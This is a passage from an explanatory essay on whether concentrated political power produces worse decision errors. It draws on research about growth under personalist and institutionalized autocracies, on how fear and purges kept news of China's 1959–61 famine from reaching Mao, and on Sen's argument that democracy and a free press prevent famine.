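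All these comparisons group institutionalized autocracies, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, with personalist ones, such as Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper revised in January 2026, separated the two in data for 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Average yearly growth was 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth a year, compounded over fifty years, makes a country's income 64 percent higher. Growth varied more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

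Institutionalized autocracies fit Sah's account well because they have almost the same average as democracies but a wider spread. Personalist autocracies have both a wider spread and a lower average, and the averaging out of individual errors cannot by itself explain the lower average.

Personalist rulers may simply take power in places that were already doing badly. To allow for this, Blattman and colleagues estimated an equation of roughly this form for each country and year:

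log income per person = a × (autocracy) + b × (personalist autocracy) + income in each of the previous four years + country effect + year effect

Here a is the difference between institutionalized autocracies and democracies, and b is the further difference that personalism makes. The country effect absorbs lasting features such as geography, and the year effect absorbs world recessions. The equation must include earlier income because regimes often change during slumps. Without it, a new regime would be blamed for a slump it inherited or credited with a recovery that was already coming. The estimates show cause and effect only if nothing else drives both the change of regime and later income. An approaching war, for example, could affect both without showing up in earlier income.

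In none of the main estimates did institutionalized autocracies differ reliably from democracies. The estimate for personalism depended on how the researchers measured it, and they tried six measures:

- One is based on the ruler's control over political offices and freedom from party and military constraints. With this measure, moving from institutionalized to personalist autocracy lowered income by about 1 percent in the first year.
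- Another counts the branches of government that can veto a change of policy. It gave a drop of about 0.9 percent.
- A classification of regimes by type gave a drop of 0.6 percent, which was not statistically significant in the main data but usually was with other income series.
- The remaining three gave small differences in the opposite direction, none of them significant.

One of the two clear results comes from counting vetoes, but one of the measures that showed no effect also tracks formal limits on the chief executive, so the results don't establish that vetoes are what matter. The six measures differ on which regimes are personalist, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, and they classify China under Mao differently. Studies also treat Iraq differently. Sen and colleagues count its collapse from 1979 to 1990 against party-based autocracy, while Blattman and colleagues name Saddam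 Hussein, who ruled Iraq for nearly all of that time, as a typical personalist dictator.

Blattman and colleagues conclude that wherever autocracies do worse than democracies, personalist regimes account for the difference. Whether autocracies do worse depends on the data. The gap appeared under five of eight definitions of autocracy, and their figures end in 2010. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) finds that more democratic countries grew more slowly from 2001 to 2019, a period that includes much of China's long boom, and that their disadvantage was even greater in 2020. These results weaken the case against centralization based on average growth, but they do not bear directly on the spread of outcomes.

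### Whether leaders make the difference

Sah's explanation requires that individual rulers matter, and that they matter more where they have more power. Simply comparing growth under different leaders cannot establish this, because growth also affects who stays in office. Coups are less likely when the economy is doing well, as the survey *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession.

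Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident since the Second World War. The timing of such a death should have nothing to do with the economy, so if growth then shifts by more than its usual fluctuations, the change of leader is the likely cause. They compared the five years before each death with the five years after. Growth shifted after the deaths of autocrats, most clearly those who had faced few constraints, but they found no such effect for democratic leaders. A one-standard-deviation improvement in leader quality raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

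This is the best evidence that concentrating power makes it matter more who holds it. The economist William Easterly accepts the finding but doubts that it explains much of the volatility. In *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), he followed up the same deaths and found that about 65 percent of a country's deviation from the world's average growth disappeared in the next five years. An effect that fades so quickly cannot explain Singapore's growth under Lee Kuan Yew, which was 3 to 4 percentage points above the world average for decades.

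Easterly also compared how much growth varied between leaders with how much it varied under the same leader. In a sample of 150 countries from 1858 to 2004, the standard deviation of growth was 5.7 percentage points between autocrats and 6.3 within a single autocrat's term. Chance explains some of the variation between autocrats, because growth under autocracy is too volatile for short terms to average it out. When Easterly simulated a world in which leaders made no difference, the variation between autocrats still came to 4.0 points. In three of his four main comparisons, leaders accounted for a larger share of the variation under democracy than under autocracy. The fourth, which used a smaller sample of countries with complete records, slightly favored the view that autocrats matter more.

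*Leader Value Added*, by Easterly and Pennings, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to growth and found that few had effects distinguishable from chance. Leaders of non-democratic countries were no more likely to have such effects than democratic leaders. Average growth during a leader's time in office was nearly useless as a measure of the leader's contribution. These findings are consistent with Jones and Olken's earlier work, because their method can detect that leaders matter in general without showing which ones were good.

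Easterly thinks many people believe in the benevolent autocrat partly because they confuse the probability that a great success is an autocracy with the probability that an autocracy is a great success. Among developing countries from 1960 to 2008, nine of the ten great growth successes were autocracies, but only nine of the 89 autocracies were great successes, and ten were great failures. The successes also attract more attention. Over the period, the New York Times ran an average of about 42,000 articles on each successful autocracy and about 5,700 on each failed one.

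The swings in growth could have other causes. Autocracies tend to be poorer, to depend more on exports of commodities such as oil, and to have more civil wars, all of which make growth less steady. When Easterly controlled for a long list of such factors, the link between autocracy and volatility was no longer statistically significant. The link was significant when he controlled for only civil war, population and commodity exports. He warns that the factors overlap too much for the test to settle the question. And if unchecked rulers make civil war more likely, as some of Blattman and colleagues' estimates suggest, then controlling for civil war removes part of the effect under study.

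Policy can also swing for reasons unrelated to a ruler's ability. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) models an autocrat who depends on a small group of supporters. In the model, policy shifts as those supporters become more or less uncertain about their own position, so it could be erratic even under a series of equally competent autocrats. Democracies in the model lack this source of volatility.

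### Official figures from autocracies

All of this research relies on national income figures, which autocrats have reason to falsify. Knutsen cites work by the economist Luis Martinez suggesting that autocracies systematically overstate their output, which would make their average growth look better than it was. Blattman and colleagues repeated Martinez's analysis for personalist regimes and found no consistent sign of systematic misreporting, so false figures probably do not account for the personalist penalty.

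Misreporting can make growth look steadier than it was, as when a government hides a disaster, or more erratic, as when it exaggerates a boom. Exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain the gap in Knutsen's figures, because autocracies would have had to inflate every swing, including the downward ones, by about half. Honest mistakes may explain some of it, since Easterly shows that growth varies more among countries with poor statistics, and many of those are autocracies. Random mistakes matter less for growth averaged over a decade, which depends only on income at the start and the end.

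### From volatile growth to decision errors

The growth record is moderately good evidence that autocracies have worse collapses than democracies. But a collapse is not always a decision error, because the ruler may have had aims other than growth, as Mobutu probably did in Zaire. Such aims may explain much of the personalist penalty. Using some measures, Blattman and colleagues found that personalist regimes had less private investment, as one would expect if owners feared that the ruler would take their property. Using others, they found fewer children in school and more deaths among young children, which fits a ruler who spends on a few supporters rather than on the public. They also list poor information and incompetent subordinates as possible causes of bad decisions, but had no direct measure of either.

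A collapse can also begin without a decision. A fall in the price of copper, for example, will hurt any country that exports it. The explanation that fits best among those Easterly considers is that established democracies absorb such shocks better because they have more varied economies and more peaceful ways of settling who bears the losses. If so, autocrats may make no more mistakes than other leaders, but their countries adjust more slowly when circumstances change. This would still support the single-point-of-failure objection, since its second premise requires only that errors under one actor be larger or harder to correct.

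Easterly's finding that growth varies mostly within leaders' terms can also be interpreted in more than one way. He takes it as evidence against the idea that good and bad autocrats explain the volatility, but a ruler can make a terrible decision and later abandon it without leaving office. Knutsen lists China's Great Leap Forward among the worst growth disasters on record. Mao was in power during both the collapse and the recovery, so a calculation like Easterly's would count both as variation within one leader's term. To find out whether Mao's decisions caused the collapse, and why it went on as long as it did, researchers have to look at what officials knew and what they told him.

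## How bad news was kept from the top in China's famine of 1959–61

Officials who fear their ruler usually obey orders, but they also hesitate to report that an order has failed. In a chapter called *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the general problem that a dictator can command praise but cannot tell whether it is sincere. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. When Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it, Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music, taking their praise as sincere.

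Wintrobe (2001) later defined the dilemma as every dictator's insecurity about how much support he really has. The more he frightens people, the less they reveal of what they think, so he has more reason to be afraid as his power grows.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this argument into a formal model. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor his opponents know which. A popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular one sees it with probability q, which rises with repression because frightened people fake their enthusiasm. If the ruler's chance of being popular was p before he saw a cheering crowd, it is now:

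p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose the ruler's chance of being popular, p, is 40 percent, and q is the chance that a crowd would cheer him even if he were unpopular. In a mild regime where q is 10 percent, seeing a cheering crowd raises his chance of being popular to 87 percent. In a harsh regime where q is 90 percent, the chance rises only to 43 percent, so he learns almost nothing from the crowd. He can call out the security forces, perhaps for no reason, or do nothing and perhaps lose power.

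Wintrobe's conclusion that repression makes a ruler less secure does not always follow, because repression also makes the security forces easier to use. In the model, a very repressive ruler always deploys them, while a moderately repressive one may instead gamble that public support is real. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, who addressed a crowd in Bucharest in 1989, was visibly shocked when it jeered, and was dead within four days.

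A ruler also needs to know whether his policies work, and he must rely on reports from officials he can promote or punish. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, draw on a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which a worker slants reports toward what the supervisor already believes. A supervisor who understands this can discount the reports. Some information is still lost, but the supervisor's decisions are not systematically biased. In China, Mao Zedong and his colleagues did discount what officials told them, but by far too little.

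### From the purge to the grain quotas

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*). Most of the dead lived in the countryside. By the late 1950s, peasants worked on collective farms, ate in communal kitchens and could not move away. The state took its share of the grain after each autumn harvest to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for imported industrial equipment. Private trade in grain was illegal, so no rising market price could reveal a shortage.

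In 1957, Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party. The amount of resentment this released surprised him, and in June the party began a campaign against "rightists", its label for people it considered disloyal. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the party gave this label to nearly half a million people, who lost their jobs or went to labor camps and collective farms. In 83 counties whose official histories include the figures, government officials made up 60 percent of the victims on average. The main ground for the label was criticizing official policy, especially on grain procurement.

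The anti-rightist campaign affected reporting almost immediately. Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, reviews a collection of documents from party archives. In April 1958, the party's central office distributed one of them, a summary describing acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. It blames local officials for failing to uncover the shortages and mentions their fear of being labeled rightists. But it does not draw what Bernstein considers the obvious conclusion, that the campaign had driven officials to collect too much grain.

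In 1958 Mao forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, the senior colleagues in charge of economic planning, to confess publicly that they had been wrong to argue for slower industrialization. The cautious leader of Henan province lost his post, while Mao promoted enthusiasts. That year Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise industrial and agricultural output very quickly.

Local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. On June 8, 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tons per hectare. By late September the record claim was 64 tons, and officials in Guangdong had claimed about 450 tons per hectare for rice. China's actual grain harvest that year averaged about 1.6 tons per hectare. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their output, from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong.

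The leaders knew that officials were exaggerating. In November 1958, Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao a harvest estimate of 425 million tons that explicitly allowed for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. Even that minimum was nearly double the actual harvest of about 200 million tons. Mao also thought some competition in extravagant claims was good for morale.

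The false figures shaped policy. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the supposed surplus, and at his suggestion farmers sowed about 10 percent less land with grain in 1959. Some 41 million workers had left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. Net grain exports reached a record 4.16 million tons in 1959.

False reports also raised the quotas. The central government told local officials to collect 80 to 90 percent of their surplus grain, so an official who had reported a surplus that didn't exist still had to deliver most of that amount. The state took 40 percent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although output had fallen by 13 percent. Officials who could not find the grain accused peasants of hiding it, searched their homes and cut off their rations. In one Sichuan county, a commune's party secretary announced that any official who refused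 to take part in beatings was a rightist.

### The Lushan conference

Mao learned of the suffering early. In late autumn 1958, according to Bernstein's earlier article *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had led to epidemics and starvation. He recognized that pressure on officials to prove they were not rightists was a major cause of these abuses. He demanded that officials correct them but would not give up the Leap.

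Mao's other remarks suggested the opposite. In March 1959, he told party leaders in Shanghai that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of their grain. He added that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Some scholars conclude that he was willing to accept mass death. Bernstein thinks he was exaggerating for effect. He notes that Mao had been concerned about 40,000 starvation deaths in Yunnan the previous October, and that soon after the Shanghai meeting he worried about 25 million people at risk of starving. But officials under pressure to deliver grain may have taken Mao's remarks literally.

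Party leaders met at Lushan in July and August 1959. Teiwes and Sun write in *Lushan Conference, July–August 1959* that Mao at first seemed ready to change the Leap significantly. Then the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized it in a personal letter to him. Mao circulated the letter, had the conference denounce Peng and his supporters as an anti-party group, and removed him from power. One participant recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that he or she had expected the Central Committee to correct the radical policies, but it instead condemned the critics as "rightist opportunists".

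Accounts differ on how much Peng told Mao about the famine. Meng and colleagues describe him as the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, and argue that acting on his concerns could have reduced the death toll. Fan and colleagues note that his letter attacked the false harvest reports and the radicalism of the Leap but did not mention famine. Either way, officials throughout the country could see that even the defense minister was not safe.

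A second, harsher campaign against rightists followed. In 1959–60 the party labeled 3.65 million officials as rightists, 70 percent of them wrongly by its own later count. The state seized a record 39.7 percent of the harvest. Even after it sold some of this back to villages, its net share was a record 28 percent.

Officials also stopped the news from traveling upward. The documents Bernstein reviewed include six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao or party committees. A county party secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. In one of them, addressed to Mao, a propaganda official described mass starvation and false harvest figures. The official was publicly humiliated and sent to do hard labor for writing it. In one Sichuan county, villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints.

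In October 1960, Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people, or 14 percent of the population. Shocked, he ordered investigations and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed more than 4 million people in 1959 and another 10 million in 1960. In 1961 the government cut procurement and imported 5.8 million tons of grain, and deaths fell to about 2 million.

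Open discussion remained difficult. According to China Books Review, the senior leader Peng Zhen complained at a party conference in January 1962 that members no longer dared to criticize anyone, and insisted that even Mao answer for his mistakes. Scholars abroad had no clear indication of the famine's scale until 1981, when the demographer Ansley Coale analyzed newly released official statistics, according to The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014).

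### Why the most productive regions starved

Meng and colleagues found that a poor harvest and heavy procurement were not enough to explain the famine. Using data for 19 provinces, they subtracted the grain the state took in 1959 from the amount produced and divided the rest by the rural population. This left an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 calories they estimated were needed to prevent high famine mortality. The 804 figure is an average that allows for the large numbers of children and old people.

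The calculation counts all the remaining grain as food, although farmers also needed seed. Setting aside a fifth for seed would still leave more than twice the survival level. The county records in He and Wu give a lower figure, with counties keeping less than 165 kilograms per person on average in each famine year. But 165 kilograms would provide about 1,600 calories a day, still about double what Meng and colleagues consider necessary for survival. Some places must therefore have had far less than the average.

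Those places were often the best farmland. In normal years, provinces that produced more grain per person had about the same death rates as others, but during the famine their death rates were higher. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, soil, land area and population. They also looked at how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990, which officials could not have manipulated at the time. Both methods gave the same pattern.

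Their explanation is that the state set quotas in advance and took a larger share from productive regions. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so officials based each quota on production two or more years earlier. In a simplified example, regions A and B have equal populations, and all figures are in kilograms per person.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
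| Quota fixed in advance | 180 | 30 |
| Food left if the forecast is right | 220 | 220 |
| Actual harvest, 20% lower | 320 | 200 |
| Food left after the fixed quota | 140 | 170 |
| Food left if the same total is taken from actual harvests | 155 | 155 |

If each person needs 150 kilograms to survive, people in region A starve even though the two regions average 155. Both harvests fell by the same percentage, but A lost 80 kilograms per person and B lost only 50, and neither quota changed. If the state had changed the quotas to 165 for A and 45 for B after the harvest, it would have collected the same amount of grain and nobody would have starved.

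Exaggerated forecasts make this worse. If A's officials had inflated the forecast to 440 kilograms and the state had raised the quota by the extra 40, A would have been left with only 100. Adjusting quotas after the harvest helps only if officials report its size honestly.

To test the explanation, Meng and colleagues projected each province's harvest from its output two years earlier and its recent growth. They then compared deaths with the gap between this forecast and the actual harvest. Mortality was roughly flat where harvests met or beat the forecast, and rose where they fell short. Where the harvest matched the forecast, the model predicts about 10.3 deaths per thousand people, close to the 10.7 recorded just before the famine.

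On this basis, inflexible procurement accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths, depending on which other influences the estimate controls for. Meng and colleagues call the calculation crude. It cannot separate the harm of taking too much grain from that of sending relief too late. Its forecasts also use the estimates of true production rather than the inflated reports, so it roughly measures the damage that out-of-date quotas would have done even if every official had reported honestly.

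Fan and colleagues doubt that the system itself was so rigid. When floods ruined harvests in 1954, the central government cut the grain it took from Hubei province from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons and sent in 450,000 tons. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, it tended to take less grain from provinces whose harvests fell. Fan and colleagues infer that the government stopped adjusting in those two years because it no longer knew what was happening.

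Meng and colleagues' figures suggest that both explanations are partly right, because the system was already rigid and the politics of the Leap made it more so. In ordinary years, each kilogram by which a harvest fell short of the forecast left the countryside with about half a kilogram less grain. During the famine, it left the countryside with about 0.7 kilograms less.

### Whether purges and ambition raised the death toll

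He and Wu tested whether fear made officials take too much grain. They gathered the number of people purged in 1957–58 for about 1,400 counties and compared changes in grain collection and death rates between counties with many purge victims and counties with few. They counted a county as over-extracted if procurement left it with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person.

Going from 55 victims, a fairly light purge, to 226, a fairly heavy one, raised the probability of over-extraction by 0.11 and the predicted death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand. Ordinary death rates were between 10 and 13 per thousand, so this difference accounts for only a modest part of the excess. But He and Wu's estimate measures only differences between counties, so it leaves out any effect of fear that the purge caused among officials everywhere, including those in counties with few victims.

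Counties with more purge victims might have been unusual in other ways. If they were simply more brutal, two earlier campaigns of repression unrelated to grain policy would probably also have predicted heavier grain extraction and more deaths, but they predicted neither. The result also held in counties that changed their party secretary after the purge, so it does not depend on one zealous leader having run both the purge and the grain extraction.

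He and Wu also used a regression discontinuity, a method that compares places just on either side of a boundary. During the civil war, the Communists controlled much of northern China before they took the south in 1949. The front moved back and forth with the fighting, so counties close to the final line were otherwise fairly similar. Those just south of the line had about twice as many purge victims in 1957–58 as those just north of it, and their death rates in 1960 were about 22 percent higher.

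If the purge caused that whole difference in mortality, the coefficient is 0.47, and doubling the number of victims raised the death rate by almost 40 percent. The main comparison implies an increase of only about 4 percent. The larger figure is much less certain, because it comes from 135 counties and is correct only if late Communist control affected famine deaths through the purge alone. That is doubtful, since earlier research cited by Meng and colleagues found that provinces the Communists took late tended to have more zealous leaders. He and Wu reduce the problem by comparing counties within the same province, but county governments could have differed too.

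The evidence on exaggeration is weaker. He and Wu matched 1,888 reports of extraordinary yields in the party newspaper, People's Daily, to the counties that made them. An increase from 55 to 226 purge victims raised a county's chance of appearing in such a report in a given year by about two percentage points. With one of their two measures of the purge, this result could fairly easily be due to chance.

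Officials could also have taken too much grain because they wanted promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, reported that provinces led by alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who could still hope to become full members, procured more than provinces led by full members. They concluded that political rank explained about 17 percent of the excess death rate. But in 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern. The journal warned that the article may contain errors that "make the core findings unreliable" and said the original data are no longer available.

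Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had already reanalyzed the question with a regression discontinuity based on rank. Among leaders close to the line between alternate and full membership, the gap in procurement was three times the average gap between the two groups. This result supports the idea that ambition mattered, but the 17 percent figure should not be relied on. Meng and colleagues cite it, and their measure of local zeal for the Leap includes purge data from Kung and Chen. Their 43 percent estimate, which omits that control, is unaffected.

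### Fear, weak administration and ideology

Adding up these estimates would not show how many deaths each cause was responsible for, because the causes affected one another. The state's limited ability to gather information is the clearest example. China had poor roads, few rural telephones and too few administrators. A committee of about seven people made nearly all the decisions about procurement, and Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six times a year. Any poor country of that size would have had trouble measuring its harvests, but the purge made it harder by sending statisticians away for re-education.

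Distrust also made fixed quotas attractive. Villages have a reason to hide grain if their quota rises with the harvest they report, and fixing the quota in advance removes that incentive. The rigidity that Meng and colleagues identify was therefore partly a response to false reporting, and it left the government unable to react when harvests actually fell.

Some accurate information existed but did not reach the central government. The head of the national statistics bureau, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever figures pleased their leaders, and to keep the real ones in case the central government asked for them. Fan and colleagues found that by 1959, provincial officials were returning more grain to villages in provinces where the famine was worse, which suggests that they knew about it, but that the central government did not reduce the amount it took out of the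 worst-hit provinces until 1961.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the center did not know about the famine. They argue that a government expecting a shortage would have little reason to export grain and sow less of it, and they note that peasants were the party's main supporters. But they infer what leaders knew from what leaders did, so their test cannot distinguish leaders who did not know from those who knew and chose to press on.

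Bernstein's 2006 article emphasizes ideology, arguing that Mao should have known from what he learned in 1958 that reviving the Leap would cause at least as many deaths, and that he "wilfully ignored" this lesson in pursuit of extreme goals. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, also argues from archival documents that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that leaders deliberately ignored it. Mao could have both ignored bad news and been kept from hearing it if the two explanations apply to different times. He rejected serious warnings before Lushan, and by punishing the people who gave them, he made it less likely that he would learn how much worse things became.

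*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper that mentions the Great Leap, models a similar spiral in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression protects a dictator for now but gives him more to lose later, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence.

Choices by people other than Mao also mattered. In 1960, the death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui and 54 in Sichuan, but only 12.3 in Shaanxi, although all three provinces had the same national leadership. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) uses county data to dispute the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the party leadership, but accepts that their zealotry contributed significantly and that the weather played only a minor role.

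The famine counts as a decision error in the sense used here only if Mao did not knowingly accept millions of deaths for the sake of industrialization. His reversal of most of the Leap's policies in 1961 suggests that he had not intended a disaster on this scale. The Leap also failed at its own goal of raising grain output, which fell instead.

The same central control had advantages when the center had good information and was willing to use it. In 1954, the center could take grain from provinces with good harvests and send it to Hubei, whereas independent provinces might have refused to give it up. In 1961, it could import grain for the whole country. But in 1959, no province could refuse to hand over grain that its people needed, and a mistaken forecast in Beijing affected all of them at once.

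Better reporting would probably have saved many lives by bringing relief sooner, but it might not have been enough. Peng's criticism reached Mao, and nobody at Lushan could overrule him when he rejected it. Amartya Sen's argument that democracies prevent famines applies to leaders who reject accurate reports as well as to poor reporting, because voters can punish a government that knows people are starving and does nothing.

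## Whether democracy and a free press prevent famine

The economist Amartya Sen argues that open politics would have protected China from its famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. The claim does not cover small famines or colonies such as British India. It also does not cover people who go hungry every year, because Sen uses "famine" to mean a sudden and severe loss of food for a large part of the population.

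Sen considers famines easy to prevent. They usually strike only some regions or occupations, and people starve because they have lost the means to get food, often while the country has enough. A government can restore those means by paying people to work on public projects, as India has done in many droughts. About 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, four years before India's independence. Droughts have threatened famine several times since, including in Bihar in 1967 and Maharashtra in 1973, but none has led to a famine on that scale.

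He also compares African countries between 1979 and 1984. Food production fell by 38 percent in Zimbabwe and 17 percent in Botswana, which both held competitive elections, but neither had a famine. Sudan and Ethiopia both had famines, although their food production fell by only 11 and 12 percent.

### What the press does and what elections do

Sen argues that reporters and opposition politicians tell the government about hunger that its own officials have missed or hidden, and that elections give it a reason to act on what it learns.

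In 1962, reviewing recent failures, Mao acknowledged to his colleagues that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". He wanted ordinary people and junior officials to speak up so that the center could plan better, but he was not proposing elections.

In Bengal in 1943, the governor knew about the hunger but did not declare a famine. British India had had Famine Codes since the 1880s, with detailed instructions that obliged officials to provide relief once they declared one. The governor, who did not answer to Bengali voters, told the viceroy that he had not made the declaration because he wanted to avoid that obligation.

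Only news reporting corrects decision errors directly. A government that knows people are starving and decides that relief costs too much may be doing exactly what it wants. Elections change its behavior because it could lose office for neglecting them.

### When doing nothing pays

Sen wrote that a democratic government facing elections and criticism "cannot help but make such an effort" to prevent famine. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, think this is too optimistic. Relief always costs somebody who is not hungry. If the government buys grain at home, food prices rise in other regions. If it imports grain or creates jobs, taxpayers have to cover the bill. A government that wants to stay in power will therefore do nothing if:

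support lost by giving relief > support lost by letting people die

Suppose a drought threatens 4 percent of voters, and another 4 percent would change their vote out of sympathy. The government would lose 8 percent of the vote by doing nothing. If the higher prices and taxes needed for relief would turn 10 percent of voters against the government, doing nothing is the better electoral strategy. Relief is the better strategy if the drought threatens 15 percent of voters, or if foreign donors supply the grain so that nobody at home has to pay.

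An autocrat makes the same comparison, but within a much smaller group. If drought ruins landowners or officers whose support he needs, he can compensate them privately and leave the villagers to starve. A democratic government has too many voters to pay off one by one, so when it acts, it tends to choose relief that reaches everyone. Plümper and Neumayer therefore expect some famine deaths under democracy, but fewer than under autocracy. In their account, relief depends on how many of the hungry have political influence, so spreading power mainly protects the people who receive some of it.

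India's response to the 1966–67 drought in Bihar, a poor state of about 50 million people, is an example of a democracy hesitating. The central government at first refused to accept how serious the drought was, partly because it considered the state government incompetent, although the Congress party ran both. The state government would not declare a famine before an election, which it lost. Its successor declared one. About 2.5 million tons of grain, mostly from the United States, then reached the stricken areas, roughly half of what the state had requested.

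Registered deaths rose by 1 per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 per thousand in 1967, which would mean about 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths. Demographers disagree about whether these records are good enough to show that the drought killed anyone, but infant deaths did rise more in the districts it hit hardest. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, also uses Bihar against Sen, arguing that the Indian press was free but its reporting was unreliable. But the election that delayed the declaration also removed the government responsible for the delay, while China in 1959 had no comparable way to replace its leaders.

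### Tests across countries

Plümper and Neumayer tested their account on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. They took most of their figures on famine deaths from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and controlled for income, civil war, population, food aid and the share of people affected. The table gives their estimates for two common measures of democracy.

| Measure of democracy | Coefficient (standard error) | Expected deaths for each extra point | Coefficient in a simpler model |
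|---|---|---|---|
| Political rights, 1 to 7 | −0.77 (0.25) | 54% fewer | −0.83 (0.23) |
| Polity score, −10 to 10 | −0.15 (0.08) | 14% fewer | −0.09 (0.07) |

The third column is calculated from the coefficient. A coefficient of −0.77 means each extra point multiplies expected deaths by e^−0.77, or about 0.46. The result for political rights holds in both models, but the Polity score result is statistically significant only in the main one.

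Food aid also worked better in democracies. The more people a famine affected, the more lives each ton of aid saved, and this effect was about four times as strong in democracies as in autocracies. That fits the prediction that autocrats divert aid to their supporters. In the 1990s, for example, much of the food aid sent to North Korea went to officials and soldiers, and whole regions received none.

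The main weakness of the test is the small number of famines. Of about 2,400 country-years, only 35 had any recorded famine deaths, and 23 of those had fewer than 1,000. Nine of the 35 occurred in democracies, with an average of about 43,000 deaths, and 26 in autocracies, with an average of about 82,000. But the 1974 famine in Bangladesh alone accounts for 1.5 million of the deaths. Plümper and Neumayer count Bangladesh as an autocracy at the time, while others have called it a democracy in name only. Counting it as a democracy would raise the democratic average to about 190,000 and lower the autocratic one to about 25,000.

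They also checked whether bad data could explain the result. They randomly changed about 15 percent of the death counts by up to half, re-estimated the model 1,000 times, and always found that political rights reduced deaths. This test addresses random errors, but autocrats who hide famines introduce systematic ones. North Korea's famine, which killed at least 600,000 people, is missing from the sample because other data on the country were lacking. Gaps like this probably make autocracies look better than they were.

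A later study extended the period to 2006 and found the same link between democracy and fewer famine deaths across 102 countries. It used mostly the same famines and death figures, so it adds little independent support. It also found that countries with less corruption and more effective administrations had fewer famine deaths, among both democracies and autocracies. A competent autocracy may therefore prevent famines too, as Kenya's government did in 1984. But the data on government quality start in 1996, so this finding rests on fewer than 500 observations and very few famines.

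Another cross-country analysis measured famine differently and found no systematic link with democracy. A graduate thesis examined civil liberties, electoral competition and participation separately. It found that civil liberties made famine less likely, but found no strong evidence that the other two did. This suggests that freedom to report and protest may matter more than voting in preventing famine. However, the index of civil liberties covers so many freedoms that the results cannot show which ones mattered.

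### Which countries and which famines count

With so few cases, small changes in definition matter a great deal. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, so Plümper and Neumayer count its famine that year, which killed about 250,000 people, as the worst under a democracy. The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* lists 22 African famines and finds only one in a democracy, the 2016 crisis in northeastern Nigeria, so it must have either classified Sudan as an autocracy or left out the 1988 famine.

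Of the other 21, 13 occurred in autocracies without meaningful elections and eight in autocracies that held unfree elections. None of the 22 occurred in a liberal democracy, meaning a democracy with the rule of law and full democratic institutions. But liberal democracies have been rare in Africa. If they made up 3 percent of the record, for example, the expected number of the 22 famines occurring in them would be less than one even if the type of regime made no difference.

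Critics of Sen also cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when both countries had elected governments. Malawi's state was weak and depended on foreign donors. Niger's government denied that there was a famine and did little. It is less clear whether these crises were substantial famines. *The Ripple that Drowns?* (Ó Gráda 2007) mentions Niger in 2005 and southern Africa in 2002 as cases where public action, markets and food aid tended to limit deaths.

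Zimbabwe is another disputed case. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argued that Zimbabwe counted as a democracy for Sen's purposes despite the harassment of journalists, because President Robert Mugabe could not keep ruling against the people's wishes and the newspapers would have reported a famine. Sen sometimes limits his claim to "functioning" democracies. That is reasonable if researchers decide which democracies function before looking at their famines, but if they treat a famine as proof that a democracy was not functioning, no evidence could count against the claim.

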